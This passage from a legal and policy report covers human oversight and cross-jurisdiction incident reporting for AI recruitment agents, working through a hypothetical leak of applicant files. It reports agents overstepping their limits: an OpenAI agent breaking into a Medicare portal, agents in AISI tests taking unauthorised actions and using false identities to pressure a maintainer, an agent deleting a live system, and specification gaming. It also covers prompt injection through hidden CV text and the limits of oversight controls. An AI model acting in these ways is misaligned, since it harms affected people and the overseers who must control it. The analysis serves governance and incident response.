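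None of these laws sets a minimum review time. In ten seconds, a recruiter can read the candidate's name, the rank and perhaps the agent's reason. That is not enough time to consider all the relevant data, which the European authorities expect, or to analyse other relevant information, which California requires. A ten-second review of a rejection that rests on an overall judgement of the candidate would probably not count as meaningful in Dublin or California, and the test that applies in London supports the same conclusion.

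A three-minute review could be meaningful if the recruiter spends it reading the application, but it would still be a formality if the recruiter never disagreed with the agent or had no authority to do so. An employer can get some idea of this from its log. If recruiters overruled 3 of 1,600 rejections, either the agent is very good or nobody is really reviewing its decisions, and a forced-error test can help the employer tell which.

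Some rejections can be reviewed more quickly. If a nursing post requires professional registration and an applicant has none, a recruiter can confirm this in the application in ten seconds, and the review could well be meaningful. If 600 of the 1,600 rejections were of this kind, checking them would take 1.7 hours. The other 1,000, at three minutes each, would take 50 hours, for a total of about 52 hours.

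If recruiters carefully checked only a sample of 160 of the 1,600 rejections, the employer would learn a good deal about the agent's accuracy, but no person would have considered the other 1,440 applicants' cases. The London company could choose to check only a sample if it met the legal safeguards. The Dublin company, with about 400 of the rejections, should plan for up to 20 hours of review a month.

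Even the longer review would let mistakes through. If 5% of the proposed rejections were wrong, that would be 80 people each month. Recruiters who caught errors at the same rate as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study would rescue about 32 of them and reject the other 48. Recruiters may do better or worse than that, because reading a CV is a different task from checking code, but the employer should still offer applicants an easy way to ask for a second look.

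### Whether the Act's oversight rules can work for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than inattentive reviewers. In their view, Article 14 assumes that people can understand what a system is doing as it acts, and that they can halt it or reverse its actions. Agents may act too fast for people to follow, especially when several work together. An automatic stop control works only if somebody foresaw the dangerous event, and an agent in a new situation may do something nobody foresaw. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has placed orders or moved money.

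They add that the seller needs detailed knowledge of the language model to explain the agent's limits, but the Act's disclosure duties for model makers are too general to provide it. Close supervision is also expensive, which weakens the reason for using an agent.

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, although controlling agents depends more on technical means such as anomaly detection and automatic logging. They mention Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, an explanation that supports their point about technical controls more than their doubts about stop buttons. They want the forthcoming harmonised standards to explain how providers of autonomous agents can meet the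 oversight duties.

The main reply is that providers can design oversight around individual actions. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, proposes that software should permit each consequential action, deny it or refer it to a person, and record the reason. The software would estimate the risk of each action and how uncertain that estimate is. An estimate of 0.4 deserves more caution if the true risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is between 0.35 and 0.45. Sirkkavaara promotes an open-source tool that works this way, but the proposal does not depend on it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a person's logged approval or rejection of a proposed action is the oversight that the Act envisages, provided the software is good at deciding when to refer an action to a person.

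This makes the workload manageable. If the software referred 1% of the recruitment agent's 24,000 monthly steps to a person, recruiters would have 240 cases a month to consider, which would take 12 hours at three minutes each. They would still have to review the rejections that the law reserves for a person, but they would not have to watch steps such as opening a calendar.

Judging actions one at a time can still miss harm, because steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful together, so the software has to consider the whole sequence. Sirkkavaara's example is an agent that reads data, exports it and then deletes the original. In a comment under the post, Remy Wehrung objected that the first question should be why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Sirkkavaara agreed that someone must justify the permissions, but replied that outsiders can check the justification only against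 a record of how the agent used them.

The reply is largely convincing for the recruitment agent. The agent's one clearly irreversible action is sending an email, which the seller can delay, and Article 14 requires proportionate oversight, not the ability to undo everything. The criticism is stronger for an agent that repairs a power network or responds to a cyber attack, where waiting for a person may cause the damage the agent is meant to prevent. The provider would then have to limit in advance what the agent can do, since nobody could step in fast enough.

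## Reporting an incident in several jurisdictions

The recruitment agent needs a recruiter's approval to reject a candidate, but not to arrange an interview. Suppose the four offices sometimes invite people from other companies to sit on interview panels, and the employer's rules allow these outsiders to receive only the time and place. On Monday 7 February 2028, after an update from the seller, the agents email the outside panel members the full application files of 300 candidates, apparently to help them prepare. Of these candidates, 120 applied in Dublin, 100 in London, 30 in Sydney and 50 in California.

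The employer now has to find out who must be told about this and by when. That depends on what each set of rules counts as an incident.

### Harm or uninstructed action

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
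- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

For a recruitment agent, the most likely kind of serious incident is a breach of fundamental rights obligations. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan decisions and privacy violations as examples from financial services. Sending 120 Dublin applicants' files to strangers would probably qualify too, although how serious a privacy breach has to be is unsettled.

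In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. Nobody outside the organisation has to be affected. An event that came close to being such an incident is a "near-miss".

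An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a hidden sentence in a CV caused the emails, the three agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would not be the primary cause of a control incident. It could still be an ordinary cyber security incident, in which an information system is the target, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident.

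| Event | Serious incident under the AI Act? | SI control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents send the 300 files on their own initiative | Probably, for the Dublin applicants | Probably |
| They send the files because of a hidden instruction in a CV | Probably, for the same applicants | No |
| The agent ranks applicants over 50 lower while doing its normal task | Probably, if this breaches equality law | No |
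| The agent tries to open payroll files and the gateway blocks it | No | Possibly, or a near-miss |

Excluding prompt injection is reasonable because organisations already have procedures for attacks. But the exclusion is hard to apply on the first morning, before anyone has searched 300 CVs for hidden text. The employer should respond first and classify the incident later, since data protection authorities will want to know about the leak however it is classified.

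### Duties on those who supply and run agents

#### The AI Act

The seller has the main reporting duty under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. It must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the seller, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

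The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If many of the Dublin applicants live in France and Germany, the seller should check whether the two-day limit applies. The seller can meet any of these limits by sending an incomplete first report and completing it later.

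The Dublin company has its own duty under Article 26 to report any serious incident it identifies immediately, first to the seller and then to any importer or distributor and the authority. The 15 days may run from the employer's discovery, so an employer that waits ten days to tell the seller could leave the seller only five days to report.

If the model maker sold its own recruitment agent, it would report to the Commission's AI Office instead, under a change made by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

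The start date of the seller's duty is less clear. The amendment postponed the classification rules and the main high-risk duties but not Article 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* dates incident reporting from 2 August 2026. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a recruitment agent as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The better reading is therefore that the seller has nothing to report under Article 73 before then. A cautious seller would still prepare now, using the draft guidance and reporting template on the European Commission's *AI Act* consultation page.

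#### Data breach and network security rules

The GDPR already applies, and its deadline is much shorter. The Dublin company must notify the Irish Data Protection Commission within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the applicants without undue delay if the risk to them is high, which is more likely if the files mention illnesses or disabilities. If the seller runs the agent on the employer's behalf and discovers the leak first, it must tell the employer without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches, so employers should check whether the rules have changed.

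The London company has the same 72 hours under UK law. The Sydney employer has up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and must notify the regulator and the applicants as soon as practicable if serious harm is likely. California requires notice to residents within 30 days of discovery, but only for certain data, such as social security numbers or medical information, which an ordinary CV may not contain. Canada and New Zealand also require notice of serious privacy breaches, but don't set a fixed number of hours.

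The EU's network security directive, NIS2, covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. NIS2 may cover the seller, as a cloud company, but not an ordinary employer. Banks and insurers report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act instead. According to A&O Shearman, they must file an additional AI Act report only for incidents that involve fundamental rights.

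### Duties on developers of frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the developers of the most powerful models, so neither requires the employer or the seller to report an AI incident.

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers:

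- access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The leak of the 300 files would not trigger either law, even if the model maker is large enough, because nobody has been injured and the leak has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

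Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice for these models adds deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists them: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The maker then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

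| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority, or the AI Office if one company makes both model and system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use the data | Data protection authority; the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours; people affected, without undue delay |
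| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors | National cyber security authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | State financial services department | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
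| US practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate agents | NIST and the NSA | None |

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations following the US practices should first meet any legal requirement, including reporting to CISA, and then share information on control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The same source mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

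### From stopping the agent to restarting it

The Dublin company should use the stop control to stop the agent before working out which authorities to notify. It also pauses the agents in London, Sydney and California, because they run the same version. NIST, the NSA and CISA advise pausing similar agents and investigating them for the same failure. The company then revokes the agents' credentials, including any keys that outside services issued to them.

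Next it preserves the evidence, before anyone makes repairs. Clearing the agent's memory, undoing the update and deleting the emails from the sent folder would destroy most of what an investigator needs. Article 73 also forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. Revoking a credential should not breach this rule, because it leaves the software unchanged, but changing the agent's instructions might.

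The October practices, as summarised by the National Law Review, give a good list of what to keep: model weights, saved versions from training, the environment the agent ran in, network logs, and the actions and tool calls that the software rejected. The employer has no access to the weights, so it should ask the seller to have the model maker keep the version the agents used. Rejected actions are easy to forget. If the agents had tried to send the files on Friday and the mail server had refused because the attachments were too large, the log of those refusals would show that the problem began before Monday. The employer should also suspend automatic deletion and copy the mail server's own log.

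The drawback of copying everything is that the copies contain the same personal data that has just leaked. The National Law Review suggests reconciling the practices with data minimisation and retention rules before an incident happens. In this case, the employer could keep one encrypted copy, record who opens it, and set a date to review whether to keep it.

The employer can then establish who was affected. If the agents' log lists 300 files but the mail server shows 312 attachments, the employer needs to explain the difference, because otherwise it might fail to notify 12 people. It also has to contact the recipients, ask them to delete the files and find out whether they forwarded any. Written confirmation from every recipient would reduce the risk to applicants, though it cannot prove that no copies remain. The agencies advise having people verify the key facts and cross-checking those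 facts with models from a different family than the one involved.

Before the agents restart, someone has to show that the new controls would have stopped the incident. One of the agencies' suggestions is to replay it, but an agent may behave differently each time. If it sends the files in 5% of attempts, there is about a 36% chance that it won't send them in any of 20 replays. With 100 replays, that chance falls to 0.6%. It is more reliable to block attachments to outside addresses in the software in front of the mail server and test that block directly. A named manager should then record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

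### The clock for the 300 files

Suppose an outside panel member, puzzled by the attachments, phones the Dublin office at 09:00 on Tuesday 8 February, and staff there alert the other three companies within minutes. The dates below are in Irish time.

| When | What is due |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 February, 09:00 | The companies become aware; they stop all four agents and revoke their credentials |
| Tuesday morning | Copies of logs, settings, memory and software versions; a pause on automatic deletion |
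| Tuesday, same day | Dublin informs the seller and the Irish market surveillance authority; the offices ask recipients to delete the files |
| Wednesday 9 February, 09:00 | NIS2 early warning, if the employer or seller is covered |
| Thursday 10 February | Seller's AI Act report, if this is a widespread infringement |
| Friday 11 February, 09:00 | Notices to the Irish and UK data protection authorities; NIS2 notification, if covered |
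| Wednesday 23 February | Seller's AI Act report in the ordinary case |
| Thursday 9 March | End of the Australian assessment period; notices to California residents, if the files contain covered data |

The table leaves out the applicants in Dublin and London because the notices to them have no fixed date. If the risk to them is high, the employer should write to them as soon as it knows who they are, even if that is before Friday.

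The 72-hour limit will probably cause the most trouble. By Friday morning the employer may know how many files went out but not why. It should notify anyway, because the GDPR lets organisations supply information in stages. The 72 hours include nights and weekends, so if the panel member had phoned on a Friday at 17:00, most of them would have passed before the office reopened.

Four offices writing separate accounts under this pressure will probably contradict one another. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, proposes a common record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the organisation contained it, and the effects. The employer could keep one record, number its versions and copy the facts in each notice from it. The legal conclusions would still differ by country.

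### Unauthorised actions by agents in 2026

The best documented case of late reporting this year is the OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government portal. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. When the portal, which holds Medicare statistics, denied it some information, the agent gained unauthorised access, read non-public files and wrote a file to the server. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI confirmed that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that its review found no sign of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the portal non-sensitive but the incident unacceptable.

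The access took place on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

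OpenAI therefore apparently had not found the incident for about 55 of the 84 days between 18 June and 10 September, and knew about it for the other 29. A reporting deadline could have shortened only those 29 days, since such deadlines normally start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. Shortening the earlier period would have required better monitoring. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A month is hard to justify on that ground, because the company could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

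SB 53 probably would not have required a report, since the incident caused no death or injury and, as far as the public record shows, the agent did not deceive OpenAI. An Australian taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law and what it means to gain unauthorised access unintentionally, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026).

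OpenAI began a review after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September it disclosed six other cases of misaligned behaviour. Eurasia Review describes tests at the United Kingdom government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 8% does not measure how often products on the market fail.

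A deployed agent caused a smaller incident that may be closer to what most companies will face. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how a customer's AI assistant booked gym classes in Australia further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate cited the case as a reminder of specification gaming, where an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

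### Whether the US practices neglect the people affected

Critics of the October practices have in mind people like the customer who lost a place on the waiting list. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company that sells incident response, so has a commercial interest in the question.

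The criticism goes too far as a description of the text. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. The three agencies advise notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their response teams. OpenAI's email to Services Australia offered a briefing and supporting evidence, roughly as the agencies now recommend, but it came late and went to the wrong place.

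The criticism is stronger when it comes to what a victim can rely on. The practices are voluntary, so Services Australia could not have demanded notice under them. They also offer much more guidance to an organisation that controls an agent than to one that finds someone else's agent in its systems. The latter cannot pause the agent, revoke the credentials it used elsewhere or read its log, and may not know whose it is.

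The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, which explains much of this. They mention deployers only to say that the practices "may also apply" to them. That would cover a company running a powerful coding agent for days at a time. The recruitment agent fits less well, because its tasks are short and recruiters supervise some of them. The employer can still use the advice on evidence, shutdown and restarting, and can ignore the passages on training.

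NIST plans to fill part of the gap by revising SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

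Until then, companies have to rely on contracts for much of this. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger provisions on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. The employer could require the seller to report any unauthorised action by the agent within 24 hours, whether or not it caused harm, and to name someone who answers the phone at night. It cannot sign such a contract with every company whose agent might reach its applicant database, so it should also publish an address for security reports and have someone check it every day, including weekends.
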